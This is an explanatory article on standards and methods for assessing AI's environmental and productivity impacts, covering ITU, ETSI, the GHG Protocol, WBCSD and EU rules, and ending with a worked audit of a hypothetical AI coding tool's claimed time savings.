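In the invented town, an AI tool cut fuel per trip by 10% and people then drove 6% more. A Tier 1 assessor who could measure the extra driving would report a saving of 3.6 units, before counting the traffic pushed onto others. A Tier 2 or 3 assessor could report 9 units. A Tier 1 assessor who thought the rebound too uncertain to calculate could also report 9, if they discussed the rebound in the report. Nobody has a good general estimate of AI's rebound, so the exception for uncertainty could cover most AI tools.

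ITU's text describes Tier 3 assessments as "not considered rigorous". Yet AIOTI's three completed examples, one on monitoring wind turbine bolts and two on inspecting factory products, are all Tier 3. A study of teleworking at the French telecoms company Orange, which ITU has presented as a use of the method, goes further by counting home heating, videoconferencing and new daily trips against the commuting that people avoided.

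### The version written for AI

In February 2026 ITU published a companion standard, L.1801, *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026). ITU developed the text jointly with the European standards body ETSI, which put its own version, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), to a member vote in April.

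The counterfactual "shall be credible and up-to-date". If it describes what users did before they had the AI system, the assessor must observe what they actually did and justify the observations, including "the absence of cherry picking". Google's estimate for fuel-efficient routes would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because Google assumes that every driver would otherwise have taken the fastest route. To comply on a before-and-after basis, Google would have to look at the routes those drivers used to take.

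Developers also have to report the impact of training separately. An assessor can leave out a process only if its mass, energy and environmental significance are each minor, and if the omissions together stay small. By the earlier rough estimate, training could add between a third of Google's published 0.03 grams per prompt and four times that figure, so it would be hard to dismiss as minor. Google could still publish a figure for part of the life cycle, but it would have to state which part.

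The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, ratified a rival specification in December 2025. Its carbon score for AI treats training differently, with one boundary for providers and another for consumers. *We open source our CO₂ emissions*, a method note from Berget AI, which tracks the emissions of each request, uses the consumer boundary, which excludes training. Two companies could therefore run the same model on the same machines, each follow a published standard, and report different footprints.

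Neither L.1801 nor ETSI's version covers national or worldwide totals, so neither applies to forecasts like the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes or Google's 5% to 10%. ITU's separate standard for world, country and city totals, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, was still under study, with a target date of November 2026.

### How much the rules change a result

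In *Beyond Counting Carbon*, a working paper from ETH Zurich, Cook, Jacob and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing methods and identified the principles that most of them share. When they recalculated a published case study to follow those principles, the result changed greatly. The estimate was also very sensitive to the choice of method. They conclude that current frameworks don't capture AI's indirect effects accurately enough to guide decisions.

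Tomlinson and colleagues compared the emissions of a page written by a person with those of a page written by AI. ETSI requires the same boundary on both sides, so an assessor who counts the writer's yearly emissions must also count those of the person typing the prompt, which cuts the AI's advantage from about 640 times to about 44. But ETSI also lets an assessor leave out anything that is identical in the two cases. For an office worker who would carry on with other work, that removes almost everything, and the AI page emits about 2 grams more. The same-boundary rule therefore excludes the 640 figure, but an assessor can still defend either of the other two results.

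I think the standards are still useful, because an assessor who follows them has to write down the counterfactual and the omissions, and a reader can then redo the calculation. But Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* that even a complete assessment of this kind, wherever its boundary is drawn, shows what a tool could save, and that real use may save less, as it did with the Californian thermostats.

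### Company inventories and the electricity rules

Most companies that report emissions use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development run together. It divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products. The protocol's 2004 corporate standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 and leaves scope 3 optional, though a separate standard sets rules for companies that report scope 3.

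Corporate emissions inventories are attributional, so they handle enabled emissions awkwardly. If Microsoft sells software to an oil company, Microsoft's inventory includes emissions from the electricity that runs the software. Emissions from any extra oil the software helps produce appear only in the inventories of the oil company and whoever burns the oil, with nothing linking them to the software. Avoided emissions are also outside the scopes, and a company that claims them must report them separately.

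The scope 2 rules are under revision. A company can currently match its electricity use with clean power bought at any time in the same year. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* explains that, under the proposals, a certificate would count only if the clean power was generated in the same hour that the company used electricity. The company would also have to show that the power could reach it.

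Suppose a data centre uses 10 megawatts around the clock, or 240 megawatt-hours a day, and its owner buys 240 megawatt-hours a day from a solar farm that runs for eight hours. Yearly matching counts all of the data centre's electricity as solar. Hourly matching would count only the 80 megawatt-hours used while the sun shines, and the company would need another source for the other two-thirds.

The GHG Protocol's consultation on revising its Scope 2 guidance opened in October 2025 and closed at the end of January 2026. *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026), by STX Group, a firm that trades environmental certificates, counts nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. It describes a split over how corporate money can best clean up the grid, with some respondents favouring strict matching and others worried about the cost and about regions with poor data. The proposals already include exemptions,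 a gradual start and protection for existing contracts. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), published in July, summarises opinion and doesn't change any rule, so the 2015 guidance still applies.

Hourly matching would make the inventories more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether a solar farm exists because of the contract, which is a question for consequential accounting. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* mentions a separate form of "impact reporting", still in development, for actions whose effects fall outside the inventory.

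### Claims about avoided emissions

WBCSD, a group of large companies, published its own guidance on avoided emissions in 2023, with three tests a company must pass before claiming any. First, the company needs a credible, science-based climate plan for its own emissions. Second, the product must be of a kind that is useful according to climate science, and it must not be directly used to find, produce or sell fossil fuels. Third, the product must contribute directly and significantly to the saving, a test meant to stop the maker of a minor component from claiming the whole saving.

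The saving is the difference between the product's life-cycle emissions and those of the most likely alternative. Companies must keep it separate from their inventory and can't subtract it from their own footprint. It is therefore acceptable to compare Google's own emissions with the 41 million tonnes that Google says its products saved, but only if nobody subtracts one from the other.

The fossil fuel test stops a software company from advertising emissions savings at an oilfield. But it doesn't require the company to report the extra oil, so the company could list the emissions its building controls avoided and omit those its drilling software enabled.

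When several companies contribute to the same saving, each may claim it in full, so a tonne saved jointly by a chipmaker, a cloud provider and an app developer could be counted three times. The earlier edition of L.1480 (ITU, 2022) had a clause on dividing an effect between organisations. In March 2026 ITU also approved L.1520, a guide to measuring how digital technology helps other sectors. According to CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals* (2026), L.1520 compares the world with and without the technology and mentions rebound, but it isn't a compliance tool.

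### What EU law adds

The strictest boundary rule is in consumer law. Since 27 September 2026, a 2024 EU directive has forbidden companies from making an environmental claim about a whole product when the claim is true of only one part or aspect of it. A firm that advertised an AI assistant as low-energy because its short text answers use little electricity would risk breaking this rule if the assistant also made videos, which use hundreds of times as much.

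The directive also bans companies from making vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless they can show outstanding environmental performance. It prohibits claims that a product is climate-neutral on the basis of purchased offsets. Companies can make promises about future performance only if they publish a detailed plan that an independent expert checks regularly.

These rules protect consumers, so they do not cover a claim that a software company makes to a steelworks. Companies also do not need approval before making a claim. The European Commission proposed such a check in 2023, but said in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

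The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' "known or estimated energy consumption". If they don't know it, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used. They have to give the document to the EU's AI Office when it asks, but they don't have to publish it, and most open-source models are exempt. The requirement covers only the model's footprint, so developers don't have to estimate what users do with the model or whether efficiency has led to more use.

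### Who checks

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Left to choice | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU's L.1480 and L.1801 | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts them | The tier, and whether to put a number on rebound | A reviewer, but ITU doesn't certify results |
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Companies whose disclosure laws rely on it | Scope 3 under the basic standard, and any avoided emissions | An auditor, where the law or the company calls for one |
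| WBCSD's guidance | Nobody | Whether to use it at all | Nobody by default |
| EU consumer rules | Companies that sell to consumers in the EU | Claims made only to other businesses | National authorities and courts, after publication |
| AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models in the EU | Publication, and all effects outside the model | The European Commission, which has had the power to fine since August 2026 |
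| UK Green Book | Government departments with spending proposals | How to value effects that have no price | The Treasury |

Ernst & Young gave limited assurance on the emissions Alphabet reports, but nobody has independently verified the larger savings Google claims for its products. ETSI's version of the AI standard at least requires a statement of full or partial compliance, with reasons for any exceptions.

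### Jobs, income and shared goods

None of the climate rules covers lost work, lost income or damage to shared resources such as free software. The Green Book covers these effects for public spending. Its boundary is the welfare of the UK population, including effects with no market price, and its tests for deadweight, displacement and leakage apply to jobs as well as emissions.

Suppose a town wants a grant to attract a robotaxi depot with 200 jobs. If 40 of those jobs would have come anyway (deadweight), 160 are left. If a quarter of the 160 go to people who live elsewhere (leakage), 120 go to residents. If the town's own taxi firms then cut 48 jobs, or 40% of the 120 (displacement), the town's net gain is 72 jobs.

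A national count includes jobs for people from the next town but subtracts the jobs that drivers lose in other towns. If 70% of the depot's 160 jobs displace jobs elsewhere, the national gain is 48. The local and national figures are both correct, but a council that published the local one in a bid for national money would be using the wrong boundary.

A company that spends its own money has no such duty. ETSI calls it "advisable" to identify effects on employment, health and safety, but doesn't say how to weigh them. Its example of a consequence tree, for programmers who use AI, includes changes in help forum traffic, visits to software documentation and the risk of security breaches. Those branches would cover what happened to Stack Overflow and Tailwind. But the tree is for calculating greenhouse gas emissions, so a question no longer posted on a forum would count only as electricity saved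 by the forum's servers.

In AIOTI's factory example, cameras and AI replace people who inspect products on a conveyor belt. The calculation counts the inspectors' travel, the energy their bodies use at work and the waste they produce as impacts of human inspection, which makes the automated system look better. But the inspectors still need food after they are replaced. If they find other jobs, most will still commute, so the reduction in travel largely disappears too. If they don't, the reduction in travel is real, but the assessment leaves out their lost wages.

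## How to audit a headline benefit figure

The eight steps in the table are a proposed way to check a company's headline figures on emissions or working hours, because no single rulebook covers both. Evaluators already use most of the steps separately, but no standards body has adopted the combination.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Omission it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim as a comparison, with a unit, period, population and counterfactual | The original calculation and its data | A missing or vague baseline |
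| 2. Map who is affected and list every exclusion with its reason | Interviews and records from outside the team that made the claim | People and costs beyond the boundary |
| 3. Apply one rule to all sectors | Sales or use of the tool by sector | Harms in sectors that the claim skips |
| 4. Ask what the tool displaced and where freed time or money went | User surveys, time and spending records | Displaced activity and rebound |
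| 5. Reconcile the unit saving with measured totals, using a held-back comparison group | Totals for people with and without the tool | Savings that disappear in real use |
| 6. Show gains and losses by who bears them | The same ledger, split by group | Losers inside a positive total |
| 7. Compute break-even values for effects that nobody can measure | The net result and the number of people or events affected | Effects that count as zero for lack of data |
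| 8. Publish the result under several boundaries and recheck it later | The full ledger and a date for new data | A flattering boundary, or an old result |

As a hypothetical example, a company with 1,000 software developers announces that its AI coding tool saved 100,000 developer hours last year.

### Restating the claim

The auditor first asks how the company got the number. Developers estimated in a survey that the tool saves them about two hours a week, and the company multiplied that by 1,000 developers and 50 working weeks. The company is therefore claiming that the 1,000 developers spent 100,000 fewer hours writing code last year than they would have spent writing the same code without the tool. This claim covers only the writing of code, and it relies on the developers' own guess about how long the work would have taken otherwise.

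Even researchers can mix up units. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that "55% faster" is the most-repeated productivity figure in the work it covers. The figure comes from a GitHub experiment in which 95 developers built a small web server, a task of about two hours. According to the review, a trial of 4,867 developers at three companies roughly halved that figure, to 26%. But the 55% is a cut in the time one task took, while the 26% is a rise in the number of tasks completed. Someone who needs 55% less time per task can do 122% more tasks in the same hours, so the two results differ by far more than a factor of two. Part of the gap arises because developers at work do much besides coding.

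A headline figure also depends on who was studied. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers made most of the gains in the three-company trial, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. A company with mostly senior engineers can't apply the 26% figure to its whole engineering staff.

Some claims fail at this step. UK government estimates of the savings and productivity benefits from digital technology and AI in public services run as high as £45 billion a year, and they informed the 2025 Spending Review, according to Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* points out that the target has no specific date. According to a note on the estimate that it quotes, officials still had to work out what the projects would cost and refine the benefits, so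 the £45 billion is still a gross figure.

### Listing the exclusions

Next, the auditor follows the code through the company and beyond it, asking who spends more or less time because of the tool. They list each group the claim leaves out, along with the company's reason. If the reason is that the effect is too small to matter, the auditor can test that with a rough estimate. A lack of data isn't evidence that the effect is small, so a group left out for that reason still needs an estimate or a break-even value.

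In the invented company, the auditor finds five exclusions and converts them all into hours.

| Excluded entry | Estimate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to other staff | 200 people in support and finance save an hour a week with scripts they make themselves | +10,000 |
| Review | Developers produce 60,000 extra pull requests, and checking each takes half an hour | −30,000 |
| Rework | One in ten of those pull requests needs a repair that takes 2.5 hours | −15,000 |
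| Tool costs | $2 million, at $100 for an hour of a developer's time | −20,000 |
| Outsiders' time | Volunteers spend two hours on each of 5,000 AI-written reports and code changes that the company's developers send to open-source projects | −10,000 |

**100,000 + 10,000 − 30,000 − 15,000 − 20,000 − 10,000 = 35,000 hours**

The tool still saves time, but about a third as much as the company announced. An auditor who looked only for costs would have missed the other staff's scripts and reported 25,000.

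For some entries, only the AI's developer has the data. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with model releases and 248 later sources. The developers' own reporting was sparse and, on environmental impact, declining. Yet only they could report with authority on infrastructure, costs and content moderators' labour. If a company refuses to supply such a figure, the refusal belongs on the list as the reason for the exclusion.

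### One rule for every sector

A general-purpose tool can do good in one industry and harm in another, and a company may be tempted to count the benefit and the harm differently. Suppose a software company sells the same forecasting system to building managers, whose emissions fall by 500,000 tonnes, and to oil producers, whose extra oil adds 300,000 tonnes. Counting every change in emissions that results from the sales gives a net saving of 200,000 tonnes.

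The company might object that its sales to oil producers added only 60,000 tonnes, because a rival would have sold them something 80% as good. That is a fair point, but building managers could have bought from the rival too. If the same 80% applies to them, the company saved 100,000 tonnes there, for a net saving of 40,000. Applying the argument only to oil would let the company claim 440,000 tonnes, eleven times as much.

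In the coding audit, the company may decide to count only people on its payroll. That rule includes support staff and reviewers but leaves out volunteers. It also means the company can't count the hours its customers save when new features arrive sooner.

### What the tool displaced and where the time went

Without an AI tool, people might use a simpler tool instead of doing the work by hand. Carbone 4's *Net Zero Initiative for IT*, a French consultancy's guidance on avoided emissions, requires the baseline to include low-tech alternatives. For the coding tool, these could be ordinary autocomplete or a library of ready-made templates. Some of the tasks might never have been done without the tool, and counting hours "saved" on them overstates the benefit.

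Using electricity for one purpose can displace another customer's supply. MIT Sloan describes a technology firm that said its new data centre would run entirely on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output didn't grow, so households and businesses had to get the same amount of power from elsewhere on a grid where coal and gas supply nearly 60% of generation. The firm's carbon account doesn't include the resulting increase in emissions.

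People also spend the money and time they save. Walsh reports that when John Sterman of MIT asks executives how they would spend the savings from an electric car, they often mention a family trip to Disney World.

*The Green Book* (2026) distinguishes benefits that release cash from those that don't, and an auditor can apply that distinction to hours saved. The 100,000 hours equal about a year's work for 50 full-time developers. If the company hires 50 fewer people, it saves their wages, though the people it didn't hire may lose something. If it keeps hiring as before, the benefit is whatever the developers did with their extra two hours a week, which release records and calendars would partly show. If they went home earlier, the developers benefited, but the company shouldn't count that time as output.

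### Checking the total against a held-back group

A held-back group is a random selection of people who get the tool later than everyone else or not at all. Any difference between the groups that chance can't explain is the tool's effect, because other influences, such as holiday seasons and new managers, affect both.

Software companies routinely run randomized experiments. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Copilot's makers test a new model. They randomly pick a small fraction of the code editor's users, split them equally between the new model and the current one, and choose the target measures before the experiment begins. Each experiment uses a fresh sample of users.

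In these tests, the comparison users have the older AI model rather than no AI, so the result measures the new model's improvement over the old one, not the value of AI coding itself. The team also calculates statistical significance separately for each measure and each candidate model, and acknowledges that it does not correct for the number of comparisons. At a 5% false-positive rate, 20 comparisons of a useless change will produce one apparent success on average.

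For evidence outside software, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) draws on randomised trials of tools that write up doctors' conversations with patients ("ambient scribes") and of AI models that help with clinical decisions.

The size of a reported benefit also depends on what is measured. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, separates what developers report, how they perform on set tasks and what they ship. Earlier randomised field experiments had conflicting results on whether AI raises the number of merged pull requests, and studies that directly track AI use find increases ranging from a few per cent to over 60%. A survey figure of two hours saved a week can't be used as a measure of shipped work.

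A developer works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so the invented company's claimed saving is 5% of working time. The three-company trial had almost five times as many developers, and its margin of error was still about 20 percentage points either way. A one-year comparison of completed tasks at this company probably could not distinguish a 5% gain from no gain. The auditor could measure something less variable, such as the time teams take over similar tasks, or run the comparison for longer. If neither works, the accurate entry is "unverified". The rest of the example assumes that a check of this kind supports the 100,000 hours, so that only the boundary is in dispute.

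The held-back group should consist of whole teams. On a mixed team, developers without the tool would still have to review what colleagues produce with it, so some of the work the tool creates would fall on the held-back group and make the tool look better than it is.

Comparison groups can disappear, as METR found when developers turned down its second trial because they didn't want to work without AI. A company can avoid this by choosing teams at random before launch and giving them the tool a few months early. After launch, it can randomly encourage some people to use a feature more, as the thermostat researchers in Ontario did.

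### Who gains and who pays

*The Green Book* sorts costs and benefits by whether they fall on the body making the proposal, other public bodies, households, businesses or charities. The same sorting is useful for private claims. In the coding audit, the company gains 45,000 hours and the open-source volunteers lose 10,000. The company could pay the volunteers $100 an hour, or $1 million in total, and still be ahead by the equivalent of 35,000 hours. Unless it does, the net figure of 35,000 hours combines the company's gain with the volunteers' uncompensated loss.

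Comparing the hours gained and lost by different groups within the company is just as revealing. Suppose 200 senior engineers do all the extra review, 150 hours each. If the tool saves each of them 100 hours of coding, each is 50 hours worse off. If it saves them almost nothing, as the three-company trial suggests it might, each loses nearly 150 hours. They could then reasonably oppose a tool that benefits the company as a whole.

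A loss of $1,000 also hurts a poor household more than a rich one. For large effects on a particular group, *The Green Book* allows analysts to multiply gains and losses by a welfare weight:

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3}$$

If ride-hailing drivers earned 70% of the national median, each pound they lost would count as about £1.59. Analysts must first adjust incomes for household size. They must also show the unweighted result alongside the weighted one, so a reader who rejects the weighting can use the unweighted figure.

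### Break-even values

Many disputed entries are guesses, and a break-even value is a quick way to test them. If the net result is *N* without an effect, and the effect falls on *n* people or events, then

$$\text{break-even size} = \frac{N}{n}$$

For example, relying on AI may make developers forget skills that they later need, but nobody at the company has measured this. Dividing 35,000 hours by 1,000 developers gives 35 hours each a year. Managers and engineers can sensibly discuss whether each developer loses almost a working week a year to forgotten skills, which they couldn't do if the entry were left blank.

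*The Green Book* calls this a switching value and requires one for the preferred option in every shortlist. It also recommends the method for benefits that have no price. The analyst works out what the benefit would need to be worth for the proposal to pay off, and explains whether that is likely.

The same calculation shows which of the estimated entries deserve more work.

| Entry | Audit's estimate | Net benefit is zero at |
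|---|---|---|
| Coding time saved | 2 hours a week | 1.3 hours a week |
| Review of an extra pull request | 30 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Extra pull requests that need a repair | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 |
| Tool cost per developer | $167 a month | $458 a month |
| Volunteers' time per report or code change | 2 hours | 9 hours |

The estimate of coding time saved has the least room for error, since a 35% overestimate would be enough to change the conclusion. Such estimates can be too high: in METR's early trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Volunteers' time affects the total least, though it may matter a great deal to the volunteers.

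An auditor can check the assumed tool cost against a real company's spending. The customer-support software firm whose developers doubled their output spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. At that rate, the invented company would pay about $10.3 million a year, equal to nearly 103,000 hours, and would have a net loss of almost 48,000 hours. Developers who use AI that heavily probably save more than two hours a week, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tool loses money. But the company can't keep quoting last year's saving if its spending grows.

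Checking break-even values one at a time can also make a benefit look more secure than it is. Review at 45 minutes and repairs for one pull request in five each look safe alone, but together they cut the net benefit from 35,000 hours to 5,000. If all four costs were 47% higher than the audit's estimates, the net benefit would be zero. These costs may well rise together, because a tool that writes worse code needs more review and more repairs and annoys more volunteers.

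### Several boundaries and a date for the recheck

The auditor then publishes the results side by side and says which decision each one suits.

| Boundary | Hours saved | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own coding time | 100,000 | A developer deciding whether to try the tool |
| The engineering department: coding, review and rework | 55,000 | A manager planning next year's staffing |
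| The company: also other staff and tool costs | 45,000 | A finance director renewing the contract |
| Everyone affected: also outsiders' time | 35,000 | A government considering a subsidy |

All four numbers are correct for their boundaries, so the company's press release could quote any of them as long as it names the boundary. "Our developers spent 100,000 fewer hours writing code, and the company gained 45,000 after its costs" would be accurate and hardly longer than the original.

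The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, makes a similar recommendation for AI in government. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) describes its briefing for people who have to judge such claims. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* reports that the institute wants studies to give ranges instead of one headline number, to run for longer, and to build measurement into a system from the start. The measures should include error rates, service quality, staff well-being and citizens' satisfaction, which hours saved don't capture.

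A recheck should use actual results rather than a new forecast. Carbone 4 prioritizes yearly after-the-fact analysis over forecasts for a product's whole life, and tells companies to update the baseline regularly because computing changes quickly. The coding company's baseline might be typing by hand in 2026 and a cheaper AI tool by 2028, in which case the same product would save far fewer hours.

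### Scores and frameworks that already exist

The best-known attempt to put AI's climate costs and benefits into one calculation is the Net Climate Impact Score from MIT. *The Net Climate Impact of AI* (Turliuk, 2025), a master's thesis supervised by Sterman, introduced the score. It is an equation that compares the emissions an AI project causes now with the benefits it may bring later. It accounts for existing AI infrastructure and for the time value of carbon, meaning that a tonne avoided today is worth more than one avoided in ten years. Zewe (2025), in *Responding to the climate impact of generative AI*, describes it as a way for policymakers, scientists and businesses to judge individual projects, and says that it can include environmental costs other than emissions.

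The score improves on studies that count only the footprint or only the savings, but it combines current emissions and benefits that may never arrive in one number. An auditor could add a break-even probability. Suppose a project emits 100 tonnes now and might avoid 1,000 tonnes in ten years. Discounted at 3% a year, the later tonnes are equivalent to 744 today, so the project breaks even if its chance of success is about 13%. A reader who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 50% can then see that they disagree about the project because of these estimates.

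Turliuk warns that without climate policy, direct and indirect rebound could undermine the savings. The later framework by Sterman and Turliuk adds faster economic growth, delays before the benefits arrive and the use of AI to produce oil and gas more cheaply. It covers most of the effects that the proposed third and fourth steps are meant to find, but only for the climate. It can't be used to weigh hours, wages or volunteers' time.

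*Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization* (Xu, Akinci and McComb, 2026) offers a simpler method that deals only with timing. It lists the emissions an AI tool avoids and causes in each year, then discounts them. In one invented case, AI controls a building's heating and cooling and saves 7.5 tonnes a year from the start. In another, AI predicts equipment faults and saves 12.5 tonnes a year, but only from the fifth year. Over ten years both save 75 tonnes. After subtracting the AI's own emissions, the fault predictor saves 67 tonnes and the heating controls save 65, but the heating controls come out ahead at any discount rate above 1.34% a year.

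Xu and colleagues also work through a university laboratory building where AI would save about 745 tonnes a year, while its computing would emit 2.4. Even if setting up the system emitted 100 tonnes, the saving would offset that within the first year. The 745 is a target, not a measurement, so an auditor should ask what happens if the building falls short. If only a quarter of the saving appeared, as in the Canadian thermostat programme, the building would save 186 tonnes, which would still offset the setup and computing emissions within a year. The calculation leaves out rebound, but rebound and any other shortfall would together have to remove about six-sevenths of the expected saving before the first year's balance turned negative.

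The five tests in *Plateau That Never Comes* are for deciding whether a company has earned the word "sustainable". Under them, whoever wants to build more data centres must show that total burdens will fall. The eight audit steps have no such requirement. A robotaxi service might add emissions and prevent injuries, and the audit should report both. A company that passes all eight steps with a large net saving could still fail the five tests if its total electricity use keeps rising.

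### Objections to wide boundaries

Widening a boundary brings in effects that nobody has measured, and there is always another effect to add. *The Green Book* sets a sensible limit by telling analysts to leave changes in national output out of the appraisal of a single proposal, because most proposals are too small to visibly affect the economy and nobody could estimate the difference credibly. By that reasoning, the coding audit should leave out economic growth. A forecast for AI as a whole should include it, because AI's effect on growth may be larger than all its other effects combined.

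Speculative entries should also stay separate from measured ones, whether they raise or lower the figure. If the auditor includes a guess about forgotten skills, the company may include a guess about products it will invent in the freed time. Both guesses belong among the break-even values, not in the 35,000.

Double counting is the more common mistake. The audit subtracts 15,000 hours for rework because the survey asked only about writing code. If it had asked how much sooner developers finish a code change, including any repairs, the 100,000 hours would already account for rework, and the correct net would be 50,000. For each pair of entries, the auditor should check whether a change in one would also change the measured value of the other.

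Payments between people in the ledger also need care. The $2 million for the tool is a cost to the company and income to the vendor. Most of it presumably pays for computers, electricity and staff, which are real costs. If a quarter is profit, that part uses up no resources, so the cost to everyone together is 15,000 hours instead of 20,000, and the widest boundary shows 40,000 hours saved. *The Green Book* starts from market prices but warns that a supplier with market power can charge far more than its inputs cost. It also excludes the further spending that follows when people receive public money, since almost any spending has that effect.

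A full audit may take too long to be worthwhile for a small claim. If an audit like this one took 400 hours, that would be little more than 1% of the net saving, but 40% of the saving for a ten-person team that claims 1,000 hours. Such a team can restate its claim, list the exclusions and calculate the break-even values in a day. It needs to go further only if a plausible value would change its decision. For Google's solar-roof tool, dividing the claimed saving by the computing emissions was enough.

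Keeping 200 developers off the tool for six months as a comparison group would also mean giving up about 3,500 hours, assuming the audit's figures for coding, review, rework and tool costs are right. That is a modest loss for testing a $2 million purchase. AI companies have little reason to pay for audits. The AI developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped customers adopt the product or satisfied a legal requirement. Large customers could therefore make the data a condition of the contract.

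The hardest objection is that an auditor also chooses a boundary, and may have a reason to prefer a low or high number. Official rules don't remove this discretion, because governments change them. The White House budget office issued a new version of its guide to regulatory analysis in 2023, then withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

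Auditors can limit their freedom by fixing the boundaries and measures before they see the data, as GitHub's engineers do with their target measures. They can also ask people with opposing interests to add to the list of exclusions, which in the coding audit might be the vendor and an open-source maintainer. Some judgement will remain, but readers can replace it with their own if the ledger is published. A reader who leaves out the volunteers' hours because they think volunteers enjoy the work gets 45,000, while one who counts those hours double because nobody asked the volunteers gets 25,000.
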